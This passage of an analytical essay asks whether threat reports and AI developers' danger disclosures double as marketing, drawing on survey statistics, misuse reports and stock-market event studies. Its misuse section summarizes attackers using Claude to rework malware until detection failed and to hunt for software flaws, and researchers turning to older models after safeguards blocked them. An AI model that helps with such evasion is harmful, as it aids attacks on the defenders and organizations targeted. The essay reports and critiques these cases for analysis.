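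A report that puts a company's founder on a magazine cover is obviously useful to a company with a small sales force. But people remember APT1 partly because Mandiant did so well, so measuring the benefit would require comparing Mandiant with similar companies that published nothing or whose reports nobody noticed.

### How a few answers become billions of dollars

A threat report covers particular attacks, but anyone selling protection also wants a figure for the total damage. For years these totals came mostly from surveys. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley of Microsoft Research, examined how reliable these totals were.

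If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people, and one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. If that person made the loss up, no other answer will cancel the error, because nobody can report a negative loss. Errors can therefore raise the estimate much more than they can lower it. The problem is worse for rare crimes: if 1 percent of people have been victims and another 1 percent habitually make things up, half of the reported cases could be false.

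Real surveys came close to these hypothetical ones. The research company Javelin surveyed 4,000 people about identity theft, and its sample included about three victims of phishing (fake messages that trick people into giving away passwords). In a 2006 survey of nearly 5,000 people for the US Federal Trade Commission, including two rejected answers would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate and tripled it. The commission's estimates of identity theft fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rose to $54 billion in 2008. Florêncio and Herley found recent claims about the value of all cybercrime ranging from $560 million to $1 trillion, the highest made by AT&T's security chief in testimony to the US Senate. They concluded that the surveys deserved "no faith whatever".

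Some of these numbers came from a government agency with nothing to sell. Bad statistical methods alone can inflate a figure, so an inflated figure is weak evidence of a sales motive. A company's choice of which available figures to repeat is more likely to reveal its motives.

### The attacks that companies leave out

Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay looked for that kind of selection in threat reports. They gathered 629 commercial reports and 71 from independent research centers, all from 2009 to 2018, and recorded who attacked whom. They expected security companies to neglect civil society, such as human rights organizations, activists and journalists, who face serious attacks but can rarely afford expensive protection.

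Only 82 of the commercial reports (13 percent) discussed a targeted threat to civil society, and it was the main subject of 22. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. Independent researchers had found such spyware on the phone of a Saudi dissident who was working with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi shortly before Khashoggi's murder. When the companies attributed an attack on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centers also found campaigns by governments that American customers would worry about less, such as those of Mexico, Ethiopia and Bahrain.

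The totals don't settle the question, because nobody knows what share of all attacks targets civil society. The independent centers can't provide a neutral baseline because they look specifically for such attacks, as the three researchers acknowledge. Deibert also directs Citizen Lab, a leading center of this kind. And a security company sees much more of what happens on its customers' networks than of what happens to a small charity, so it could miss these attacks without deciding to leave them out.

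The case studies are better evidence that companies choose which attacks to report. Two investigations of APT28, a hacking group that US prosecutors attribute to Russian military intelligence, found that civil society made up 21 percent and 36 percent of its targets. Yet of 57 commercial reports on the group, 15 mentioned civil society and only two gave it priority. In another case, Trend Micro described a group that attacked governments, hospitals and high-tech firms. Its technical appendix listed a web address containing the word "tibetnews", a sign of Tibetan victims, but the main text did not mention them. The researchers don't consider this conclusive, though it suggests that the company had evidence of these victims when it chose what to write about.

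Someone who read only commercial reports could get a distorted idea of whom hackers attack, even if every report were accurate. Nothing here implies that the published attacks were invented.

### Why other defenders still want the reports

Threat reports can be useful even when a company publishes them to find customers. A hospital that has never paid Mandiant can search its network records for the addresses listed in the APT1 report. Thousands of other organizations can use the same list without making it less useful to the hospital, which is why some scholars describe these reports as a public good.

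Publishing a threat report also has drawbacks for the vendor. Mandiant warned that hackers would change their methods after reading its report and become harder to track, and that it expected reprisals from China. It also made an accusation specific enough for skeptics to challenge. It described the one other explanation it could think of, that a second well-funded organization of Chinese speakers was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates, and called it unlikely.

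Security companies' reports have even helped scholars challenge some fears. In 2010 William Lynn, then the US deputy defense secretary, wrote that a dozen determined programmers could threaten the United States if they found the right vulnerability. Jon Lindsay later relied mainly on security companies' analyses to study Stuxnet, the first malware known to have caused physical damage. He concluded that such an attack was generally beyond a lone hacker, a small group of amateurs or even organized crime. The companies had an interest in frightening people, but they had published enough technical detail to support his conclusion.

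### Misuse reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

AI developers now publish threat reports too. Their investigators look for criminals and spies among their users, ban the accounts and publish selected cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a process that ends with the company sharing its findings with governments, other investigators and the public. Developers' misuse reports vary considerably in how powerful they make AI seem.

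OpenAI's reports are the least dramatic of the three, and they don't make ChatGPT look like a formidable weapon. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October, reports that attackers mostly fitted AI into the methods they already used. The next edition, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), is largely about romance scams, fake law firms and propaganda. Workers in one scam network, probably in Cambodia, asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Some AI-written propaganda posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the use of AI.

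OpenAI does promote itself in a milder way. It called AI a "force multiplier" for its investigators in the June 2025 edition of its threat report, quoted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (Schneier, 2025). In the 2026 edition, it described how its model refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The campaign apparently went ahead without the model's help. This account makes ChatGPT look well behaved, which may matter more to many customers than whether it looks dangerous.

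OpenAI's evidence about damage is open to a criticism like Florêncio and Herley's, because it came mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT about their earnings. The scammers' figures suggested they were making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI warned that it could not verify this.

Google's headlines have become more alarming. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, later recalled that in January 2025 the company reported that attackers used its Gemini models mostly to save time. That November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase" in which malware used AI to change its behavior mid-attack. On November 16, 2026, Google published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), whose description said it would explain the attackers' new methods and how a product called Google AI Threat Defense uses Gemini against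 them. Six days later, *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) repeated the headline on the technology site SlashGear.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that AI models became much better at hacking over the same period, so the rising alarm is not necessarily exaggeration. Google's longer reports also contain much that is less alarming. The May edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), states that attackers most often used AI for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary users do, and that propagandists had gained no breakthrough abilities from it.

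The main news in that edition was a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about), the first that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. Google based this on the style of the code, which was full of textbook explanations and included a severity score that the AI had apparently made up. The exploit bypassed a second login check, but only for someone who already had a valid password. Google did not think Gemini was involved. Google did not name the affected program, so outsiders would have had trouble repeating the analysis.

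Anthropic makes the strongest claims about what its own models did for attackers. Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that used Claude to check whether security software had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Another group, in Hunan, China, included two undergraduates and had Claude search around the clock for flaws in security products and network equipment. One of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. In November 2025, Anthropic had reported autonomous attacks in a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign. By September 2026, it had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated.

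Anthropic concluded that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and CyberScoop opened its news story with that claim. Anthropic also wrote of measuring uplift, meaning the extra speed, scale and depth that AI gave the attackers. But unlike the bioweapons trial described earlier, these cases have no control group, so the uplift figure depends on an investigator's estimate of what the same people would have managed alone.

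### The selling points in a misuse report

A researcher at a security company told Maschmeyer and colleagues that an attack needs something unique to make it into a public report. Anthropic applies much the same rule. It wrote that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had chosen the most notable and novel ones. This is a fair warning to readers, but a news story about undergraduates running an exploit workshop may leave the warning out.

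Anthropic also analyzed a less selective sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that 67.3 percent of them had used AI for offensive work such as writing malware. Because the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, the figure doesn't show how common such misuse is among all users or what more careful attackers did.

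Stories of misuse can also make a model look desirable. One group of Russian-speaking criminals attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. According to Anthropic, they wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen routes without success. Anthropic also accused seven Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. It also alleged that two of the seven, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot had presented the answers as its own model's. A reader could easily infer that competitors think Claude is better than what they can build.

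Here threat reports come close to what Amdahl complained about. Anthropic told readers that Moonshot and DeepSeek had exposed their customers' private data to another company, which is a good reason to avoid them and perhaps buy from Anthropic instead. The accusation may well be true, and either company's customers would want to know. But Anthropic benefits commercially if people believe it, and the evidence is in its own records.

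The reports also offer remedies. A link above Google's summary of the threats in May invited readers to contact the company and see a demonstration of its security service. Anthropic described how researchers at Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model. This account makes Anthropic's newest model look better protected than a competitor's, but also better protected than one of Anthropic's own. Project Glasswing likewise paired a warning with access to the model that could help address it.

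### When the abused product is your own

Unlike Mandiant, which did not supply the Chinese army's tools, Anthropic is reporting misuse of its own product. It reports that one French-speaking activist used Claude for a month, on stolen access keys, to attack political parties and media companies. The activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from a single campaign platform. In reporting this, Anthropic admits that its safeguards failed to stop the activist in time. A company deciding whether to trust Anthropic could count that against it, so the admission is partly a statement against interest.

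The embarrassment is limited because Anthropic can present each case as one it stopped. It wrote that attackers had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it found no misuse of Fable or the Mythos models apart from one case of copying. This makes its most capable products look strong and almost blameless. That may be accurate, because those models were newer and had stricter safeguards. But a developer can report only the misuse it detects, so its report would omit anyone who got past those safeguards unnoticed.

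A security vendor wants customers to know that it sees a great deal, because they pay it to watch. An AI developer, however, finds misuse by examining what people do with its model. In the cases involving Moonshot and DeepSeek, Anthropic described surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu, internal documents from a Chinese technology company, and working passwords for a Russian government database. A bank's security chief might find such vigilance reassuring, but its lawyers might ask what Anthropic could learn about the bank.

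Outsiders can check only part of what a developer reports. Anthropic published addresses and other indicators for several groups, which defenders can look up in their own records, as they did with Mandiant's list. Microsoft had also described one of the Russian-speaking group's methods, a trick involving hotel Wi-Fi, in July 2026, so there is a second account of those attacks. But neither the indicators nor Microsoft's account shows how much Claude contributed. The attackers' conversations with the model would show that, but outsiders don't have them. Anyone worried about criti-hype has the most reason to check the claim about Claude's contribution, because that is the part that advertises the model.

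Google sells both security services and an AI model, Gemini. It also owns Mandiant, whose investigations supply some of the material for its threat reports. In May it disclosed that a Chinese hacking group had used Gemini to build software for hiding its traffic, and that Android malware had sent requests to Gemini to decide which buttons to press. The same report described attackers who pooled accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. Google can profit from fear of AI attacks whichever developer's model the attackers used, so it has a stronger reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to publicize the general danger. Like them, it also has a reason to play down its own model's part in the attacks.

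Developers could remove much of the doubt about whether the cases they publicize are typical by also publishing an anonymized random sample of banned accounts. Readers could then see how much the undergraduates in Hunan differ from the usual offender. Establishing how much the model contributed is harder, because it would take an outside investigator with access to the conversations, and probably also a test of how far similar attackers get without the model.

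## How investors have responded to danger disclosures

Investors respond to a warning by buying or selling shares, and stock exchanges record the price minute by minute, so their reactions are easier to study than those of customers, who may take months to decide and seldom explain why. But Anthropic and OpenAI were private companies when they issued their warnings in spring and September 2026, and Google DeepMind is only one part of Alphabet, so no share price shows from day to day what investors think a frontier developer is worth. The evidence comes from the shares of other companies, especially security vendors, and from the few occasions when investors negotiated a price for Anthropic.

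### How an event study works

A share that falls 6 percent on the day of a warning may have fallen because of the warning or because everything fell. An event study estimates how the share would normally have moved, given what the market did that day. The rest of the movement is the abnormal return, which Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, defines in the usual way:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

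Beta is the share's usual sensitivity to the market. A share with a beta of 1.2 tends to fall 1.2 percent when the market falls 1 percent. Alpha is the share's average daily return apart from the market's effect, and is usually small enough to ignore in a rough calculation. Researchers estimate both from a period before the event. Gong, of University College London, used about 100 trading days ending about 20 days before the event, to make early rumors less likely to distort the estimates. Researchers also add up the abnormal returns over several days to get a cumulative abnormal return, which allows for news that gets out early or that investors are slow to react to.

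The method attributes any unusual price movement in those days to the event, even if unrelated news about the same company caused it. It also detects only reactions to surprises. If investors already expected a dangerous capability finding, the price won't move when the developer publishes it, however much they care about it.

### The Mythos leak of March 2026

On March 26, Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left about 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could open them. According to Sharecast News (2026), the files included drafts about Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic was testing and considered its most powerful yet. Maliarenko, writing for the investment site Oninvest, quotes a draft blog post in which Anthropic wrote that the model "poses unprecedented cybersecurity risks."

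Security shares fell the next day, and reports of the size of the fall vary with the time of measurement. Sharecast reported CrowdStrike down 5.4 percent late in the morning in New York, and Maliarenko reported it down 7.8 percent at its lowest point. Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk* reports that CrowdStrike fell 7 percent and Palo Alto Networks 6 percent over the whole session.

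It was a bad day for shares in general. The Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/27/2026* (2026) has the S&P 500 down 1.7 percent and the Nasdaq composite down 2.1 percent. If Palo Alto's beta was 1.2, which is an assumption and not an estimate, the market accounts for about 2 of the 6 percentage points:

−6 − (1.2 × −1.7) ≈ −4.0

The same calculation gives about −5.0 percent for CrowdStrike. The results are sensitive to the assumptions. Palo Alto's abnormal return would be only −2.6 percent with a beta of 2, and −3.5 percent with a beta of 1.2 measured against the Nasdaq, which has more technology companies.

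The significance of a 4 percent move depends on how much the share normally moves. If the standard deviation of its daily abnormal return is 2 percentage points, chance alone would produce a move of at least 4 points, up or down, on about one day in 20. Several security shares fell on March 27, but they aren't fully independent confirmation, because shares in one industry often move together. The Global X Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds security shares, was down 6.1 percent that day and more than 20 percent for the year, so investors had been selling the sector for months before the leak.

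The fall seems to reflect fear of a competitor more than fear of hackers. If investors had mainly expected Mythos to cause more attacks, they might have bought shares in the companies that stop attacks, but they sold them. Yahoo! Finance's *Cybersecurity Stocks Take a Hit* explained that investors were weighing the risk that an AI model could automate threat detection and make established vendors' expensive products ordinary. Tenable, which helps customers track weaknesses in their systems, was down 8.3 percent late that morning, more than CrowdStrike, Palo Alto or Zscaler.

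The investment bank Berenberg agreed that the news was not good for Tenable and two similar companies, but called the wider sell-off harsh. It said Anthropic's existing security tools help programmers write code with fewer flaws, an area that makes up only about 1.2 percent of the security market. Berenberg argued that companies would still need firewalls and other products to protect their networks while the code runs.

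*Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026), a note from the broker XTB, raised the possibility that Anthropic had leaked the drafts on purpose to revive enthusiasm for AI. XTB had no evidence for this, and said the leak could also mean that Anthropic could not use its own tools properly or that the tools were weaker than it claimed. If the leak was an accident, Anthropic did not choose when the drafts became public. But the draft was written as a blog post, so whoever wrote it may still have expected the warning to help sell the model.

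### An ordinary product launch in February

Five weeks earlier, the same shares had fallen after Anthropic launched an ordinary product, Claude Code Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Anthropic announced it at 1 p.m. New York time on Friday, February 20, and security shares began falling within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026).

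Investors kept selling on Monday. Quinn, in *Claude’s Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling*, cites Reuters for falls of around 11 percent in CrowdStrike and Zscaler and 5 percent in Palo Alto. B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) reports smaller falls of nearly 10 percent in CrowdStrike and Zscaler and 3 percent in Palo Alto. By Tuesday, CrowdStrike had lost almost 17 percent since the launch and Palo Alto 8.6 percent.

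Analysts again thought investors had overreacted. Barclays said the sell-off "seems incongruent" because the tool did not directly replace the big vendors' products, according to Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare*. George Kurtz, who runs CrowdStrike, wrote that his products and Anthropic's tool addressed different problems. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at Baird, saw the fall as part of a "narrative-led selloff" that had already hit legal and software companies after Anthropic released similar add-ons for their industries. IBM fell more than 13 percent that Monday, after Anthropic claimed that Claude could help customers modernize programs in COBOL, an old language that many banks still run on IBM machines.

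Investors learned from these announcements that Claude could do work customers were paying other companies to do, and they sold those companies' shares. None of the announcements was a danger warning.

### What the danger wording added

The table shows one-day changes, not adjusted for market movements. It also includes April 7, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing with both companies among the partners.

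| News | Danger warning? | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 23: Claude Code Security, second day of trading | No | −10% to −11% | −3% to −5% |
| March 27: leaked Mythos drafts | Yes | −7% | −6% |
| April 7: Project Glasswing | Yes | +6.2% | nearly +5% |

CrowdStrike lost more after the product launch in February than after the warning in March. Its abnormal loss on February 23 would have been as small as March's 5 percent only if the S&P 500 had fallen by more than 4 percent that day. Stocktwits reported at about that time that a fund tracking the index was down only 0.2 percent for the year. Palo Alto's two falls were probably similar in size after adjusting for the market's fall that day in March.

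Investors therefore did not need a danger warning to decide that Anthropic was a threat to security vendors. The leaked draft both warned of danger and revealed that a more powerful model was coming, and either message could have moved the price. The warning may have made the claim of power more believable, as the first premise of the criti-hype argument requires, or it may have added nothing. It may even have limited the fall, if some investors took it to mean that new threats would bring security companies new customers. The two events also differed in other ways. The idea that Claude could compete with security vendors was newer in February, and investors were then reacting to a real product rather than, as in March, to a draft about a model they couldn't buy.

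April is the better comparison because the model was the same. Anthropic's warning was now official and much more detailed, yet CrowdStrike's stock had its best day in more than six months. The obvious change was that the two companies, which had looked like victims of Mythos in March, were now among the few allowed to use it. Investors seem to have cared more about who would earn money from the model than about how dangerous it was. A stricter test would compare the partners' share price moves with those of Zscaler and Fortinet on the same day, since neither was listed as a launch partner.

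These price changes are indirect evidence of how danger disclosures affect the developer. Anthropic does not gain money directly when CrowdStrike's shares fall, but the fall suggests that investors believed Anthropic's models were good enough to take customers from a large security company. Investors who believe that might also pay more for a stake in Anthropic. However, they already believed it by February, because of a product announcement.

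### Academic studies of AI news

Gong's event study covers the same days in February but different companies. Its sample of 31 includes eight companies that earn money from maintaining or replacing old software, such as IBM and Accenture, and 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on that software. The other seven are large software companies, which serve as the benchmark instead of the whole market. Over the three days centered on February 24, the average cumulative abnormal return was −6.39 percent for the first group and −2.61 percent for the second.

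Most of the first group's loss came before February 24, the day Gong treats as the event. The average for February 24 and 25 was −0.92 percent, so about 5.5 of the 6.4 points were lost on February 23, when IBM fell steeply. As one of eight companies, IBM would account for roughly 1.6 points. Reuters reported IBM's fall on February 24. A researcher who picks a date because prices have just moved is likely to find a large effect, so a study of danger warnings should take its dates from the developers' announcements.

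The banks and insurers also lost value, even though they might have been expected to gain from cheaper modernization. The software-maintenance companies lost more, but in Gong's analysis, which he calls exploratory, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

None of the three dates in the study marked a dangerous capability finding, and the sample includes no security companies. The closest to a warning was Anthropic's March 5 report on how AI might affect jobs. The banks and insurers lost 3.06 percent around that date, while the software-maintenance companies hardly moved. The study is most useful to the criti-hype argument as a baseline. If investors sold IBM because of what Anthropic said about COBOL, Anthropic could move a large company's share price without raising fears about weapons or hackers.

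A much larger study, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), looks at model releases in general. It uses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The data cover 380 trillion tokens between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 2 percent of current worldwide use. The economists built a weekly measure of growth in AI use from the number of tokens, the money spent and the number of active users, then ranked companies by how closely their share prices had moved with it.

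Shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by 1.7 percent over five days around releases by the leading developers. Adjusting for well-known patterns in share returns, such as differences between large and small companies, reduced the gap to 0.9 percent and weakened the evidence for it. Releases by other developers had less effect. The most exposed shares also did better in weeks with no frontier release, by about 0.34 percent a week, so releases explain only part of their advantage.

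A new frontier model usually comes with a system card, but also with benchmark scores, a price list and often a product that customers can try the same day. Borri and colleagues compare frontier releases with other releases, and do not separate alarming releases from reassuring ones. Someone could use their method to check whether the gap between frontier and other releases is wider when a developer announces that a model has crossed a danger threshold. It would be hard to find equally capable models that had not crossed it, because the thresholds depend largely on capability.

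Borri and colleagues also cite a study of an earlier case, which found that after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT, companies whose work was most exposed to such models gained about 5 percent relative to the least exposed. Here too, investors responded strongly to the launch of a useful product, which OpenAI did not present as a finding of dangerous capabilities.

### A benchmark for ordinary bad news

Danger findings can also be bad news for the company that publishes them, so investors' reactions to other embarrassing disclosures are a useful comparison. Since 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to report any cyberattack serious enough to matter to a reasonable investor. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, collected 54 of these reports from 36 companies and measured how the company's share price changed from the close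 before each filing to the close five trading days after it.

The average return was −3.07 percent. Block did not subtract the market's movement, so part of the fall may have been unrelated to the attacks. Returns also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.36 percentage points, so a fall of 6 percent would not stand out in this sample. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49 percent on average, while larger companies gained 0.43 percent.

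Shares of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto, both large companies, fell 6 to 7 percent in one day because of another company's draft blog post. Large companies that admitted they had been hacked lost nothing on average over a week. The comparison is rough, since the time periods differ and news of some attacks may have come out before the official filing. Still, the difference makes sense if investors see a break-in as a one-time expense and a new competitor as a threat to years of revenue.

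Investors' responses matter for the third premise of the criti-hype argument, that a warning helps the developer more than it harms it. If investors treated a danger finding as another passing embarrassment, a large developer could publish it and lose little of its value. They would have more reason to react if the finding meant that the developer could not sell the model or that governments would restrict the next one. Investors had to consider that possibility in September.

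### The market after the September warnings

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8 with a warning about extinction. Four days later, on a Saturday, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Before the markets opened on Monday, Bloomberg summarized expectations in the headline *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026).

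Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was down almost 6 percent that Monday morning, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were up between 1.4 and 2 percent. Nvidia closed down 3.36 percent, losing about $177 billion in market value, and the Nasdaq closed down 0.56 percent, according to *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), an article by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经). Even if Nvidia's beta against the Nasdaq was as high as 2, its abnormal return that day was about −2.2 percent.

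Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. Nvidia needs its customers to keep building data centers. If AI progress slowed, Google and Microsoft could stop building, keep earning money from what they already had, and end up with more cash. He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic. Luria doubted that the slowdown would happen, because no company had announced a halt to training.

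Oil had also passed $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5 percent, and investors expected another rise in interest rates. These are good reasons for shares to fall in general, but the fear of a slowdown better explains why chipmakers fell while their biggest customers rose, although chip shares tend to swing more than the market.

Investors were apparently trading on the proposal to slow down rather than on the chance of extinction. Share prices are a poor guide to beliefs about extinction, since no one could collect on a bet that it will happen. Yicai's figures imply that Nvidia's shares fell about 5 percent in the four trading days beginning with Coxon's resignation, before Amodei's essay appeared. But the fall is not clearly linked to Coxon's posts. The shares had risen 8.74 percent in one day in late August, after a very optimistic sales forecast, and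 some investors may have been taking profits.

The warnings may also have changed what investors would pay for the developers themselves, but there is little public evidence on this. Private shares trade irregularly and often at undisclosed prices, so they provide no daily series for an event study. The clearest public proxy for OpenAI was SoftBank, one of its largest investors. SoftBank's shares fell 10 percent in Japan that Monday, according to 凤凰网科技's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage. The fall counts against the idea that talk of danger made OpenAI more attractive, but SoftBank has other AI investments, and its shareholders may have been reacting to the proposed slowdown. Shares of Amazon and Alphabet, which both own stakes in Anthropic, moved in opposite directions.

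This is some evidence against the view that any alarming statement by an AI executive is good for business. The leaked Mythos draft had paired its warning with a new product, but this warning came with a proposal to do less, and investors marked down the companies that depend on AI spending.

### The recovery of security shares

Security stocks were among the winners in September, with CrowdStrike rising 17.1 percent and Palo Alto 10.8 percent in the week to September 18. Thoelcke (2026) wrote in *CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks Are Soaring* that investors had responded to the warnings by moving money from chipmakers into security, reasoning that companies spend more on protection when threats get worse. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, had also argued publicly that AI developers would keep advancing whatever any single company decided.

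By then both stocks had roughly doubled since the start of the year. Palo Alto had traded at $146 the day after the Mythos leak was reported and was at $371.92 before the market opened on September 18, a rise of about 155 percent in less than six months. The gains continued into October. In *CrowdStrike Is Up 124% in 2026, Fortinet Is Up 142%*, Moadel (2026) described a sector that had outperformed every benchmark.

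Some investors had seen an opportunity much earlier. In April a columnist for The Information argued that there had never been a better time to buy CrowdStrike and Palo Alto, citing Mythos and a series of break-ins at young technology companies. The columnist saw the model as a reason to buy more security products, whereas many investors in March had treated it as a substitute for them.

An event study can't show how much of the recovery came from danger warnings. If a share's abnormal return has a daily standard deviation of 2 percentage points, its random movements over 120 trading days will have a standard deviation of about 22 points. Palo Alto's rise was far larger than that, but the companies also had good business news over those months. Thoelcke reports that growth in CrowdStrike's new subscription revenue had reached 51 percent. Three investment firms raised their price targets for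 CrowdStrike after its annual conference. Thoelcke thought the latest jump had more to do with commentary than new sales, and noted that CrowdStrike was trading at 192 times its forecast earnings.

Fortinet gained even though it was not a launch partner for Mythos Preview, and by October it had done better than CrowdStrike, which was one. A partnership with Anthropic may explain the jump in April, but companies did not need one to benefit from the wider rally.

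If the warnings acted as advertising to investors, they mostly advertised companies that sell protection against AI. Security vendors have long promoted themselves in a similar way with their own threat reports, but here the warnings came from another company. Anthropic gains from demand for this protection only if the vendors or their customers also pay for its models.

### Anthropic's private valuation

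Anthropic's own valuation is the figure that seems to support the criti-hype argument best. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in late May. The Mythos leak and Project Glasswing came between those dates, and Gary Marcus pointed to this increase.

Anthropic's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, grew faster than its valuation. Revenue rose about 3.4-fold, from $14 billion when the company announced the February investment to about $47 billion by late May, while the valuation rose 2.5-fold. Investors paid about $27 for each dollar of annualized revenue in February and about $21 in May. An investor who knew nothing of Mythos and applied February's ratio to May's revenue would have valued Anthropic at nearly $1.3 trillion.

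This does not show that the warnings lowered the valuation. Investors often pay less per dollar of revenue as a company gets bigger, because they expect its growth to slow. Without the warnings, the May figure might have been $19 per dollar of revenue instead of $21. In that case, the warnings would have added more than $70 billion to Anthropic's valuation, but an outsider could not detect this by comparing the two valuations.

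The warning may also have contributed to revenue growth. If publicity about Mythos persuaded companies to sign up for other Claude models, some of the $47 billion resulted from the warning, and attributing the higher valuation to revenue would hide the promotional effect that critics describe. To identify that effect, a researcher would need to know why customers signed up.

An event study can't be used here because it needs daily prices, a period of normal trading and a market for comparison, and Anthropic had only two prices, about three months apart. A few large investors negotiated those prices, and such investors can usually see a company's accounts and question its managers before investing. They may have known about Mythos before the public did. Anthropic also launched other products in those months, including Claude Code Security.

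Investors' records would be more informative than the valuations. A memo recommending the investment might cite the thousands of software flaws as proof of the model's quality, list them among the legal risks, or omit them. Offers that the same investor made shortly before and after April 7 would be even more informative, because little else about the company would have changed.

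## How customers, the press and the public have responded

Share prices show how investors reacted to danger warnings, but the criti-hype argument depends mainly on how customers react. It holds that they will think better of a model described as dangerous and want to buy it. Marketing researchers have tested whether warnings about cigarettes, sweeteners and medicines can make people want those products. The experiments on AI are newer, and they measure what people believe more than what they would buy.

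### Warnings that raise sales after a delay

*Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) describes four experiments in Israel. In the first, 71 smokers saw an ad for an unfamiliar cigarette brand. Half saw a version that also warned of smoking's risks. Everyone could then order packs at $2 each, for delivery either within a day or in three months. In the second, 74 women who used artificial sweeteners could buy an advertised brand, either right after seeing the ad or two weeks later. The table gives the average number each group chose to buy.

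| Product and timing | Ad without a warning | Ad with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, delivery within a day | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Cigarettes, delivery in three months | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| Sweetener, offered at once | 5.50 | 0.33 |
| Sweetener, offered two weeks later | 0.80 | 2.92 |

The warning put people off when there was no delay, but with a delay, people who had seen it bought more than people who had not. Steinhart and colleagues explain this by two opposite effects. A warning makes people worry about side effects, but it also makes the ad look more honest because it gives both sides. When a purchase is far off, or people saw the ad long ago, they think in general terms, so they worry less about the side effects but still see the ad as honest.

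Their experiment with a hair-loss medicine supports this. Among 76 men, those who rated the product immediately found it less attractive if the ad warned of weight gain. Two weeks later, the ad with the warning did better, scoring 4.94 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.35 for the ad without it, and men found it more trustworthy. The researchers showed the cigarette ad to 23 marketing professors, who thought opinions were more likely to worsen over time than to improve.

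Each group had only about 18 people, so a few large orders could have produced much of the cigarette result. The 5.16-pack average had a standard deviation of 7.38, and in a group of 17, one order of 34 packs raises the average by two. A warning followed by a wait also did not always sell the most. Women who saw no warning and could buy the sweetener at once bought nearly twice as much as those who had seen a warning two weeks before.

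Most companies that read Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview in April could not buy the model then, so they had a delay of this kind. If the effect carries over to AI, some of them may have forgotten the details of the danger and remembered Anthropic as candid. The company would then benefit from seeming candid, whereas the first premise of the criti-hype argument is that danger makes the model look powerful.

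Several decades of research on "two-sided" advertising, which admits a drawback, have also fairly often found that the admission makes the seller more credible. The results for buying are less consistent, and in some studies people became less willing to buy. Steinhart and colleagues draw on this research, including a 2006 meta-analysis by the marketing scholar Martin Eisend. It may also matter whether the seller had to make the admission. They tried to test this in pilot studies, but most participants did not believe that the company had volunteered the warning. Readers who assume that a regulator required a system card might likewise give the developer little credit for candor.

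### Side effects as a sign of strength

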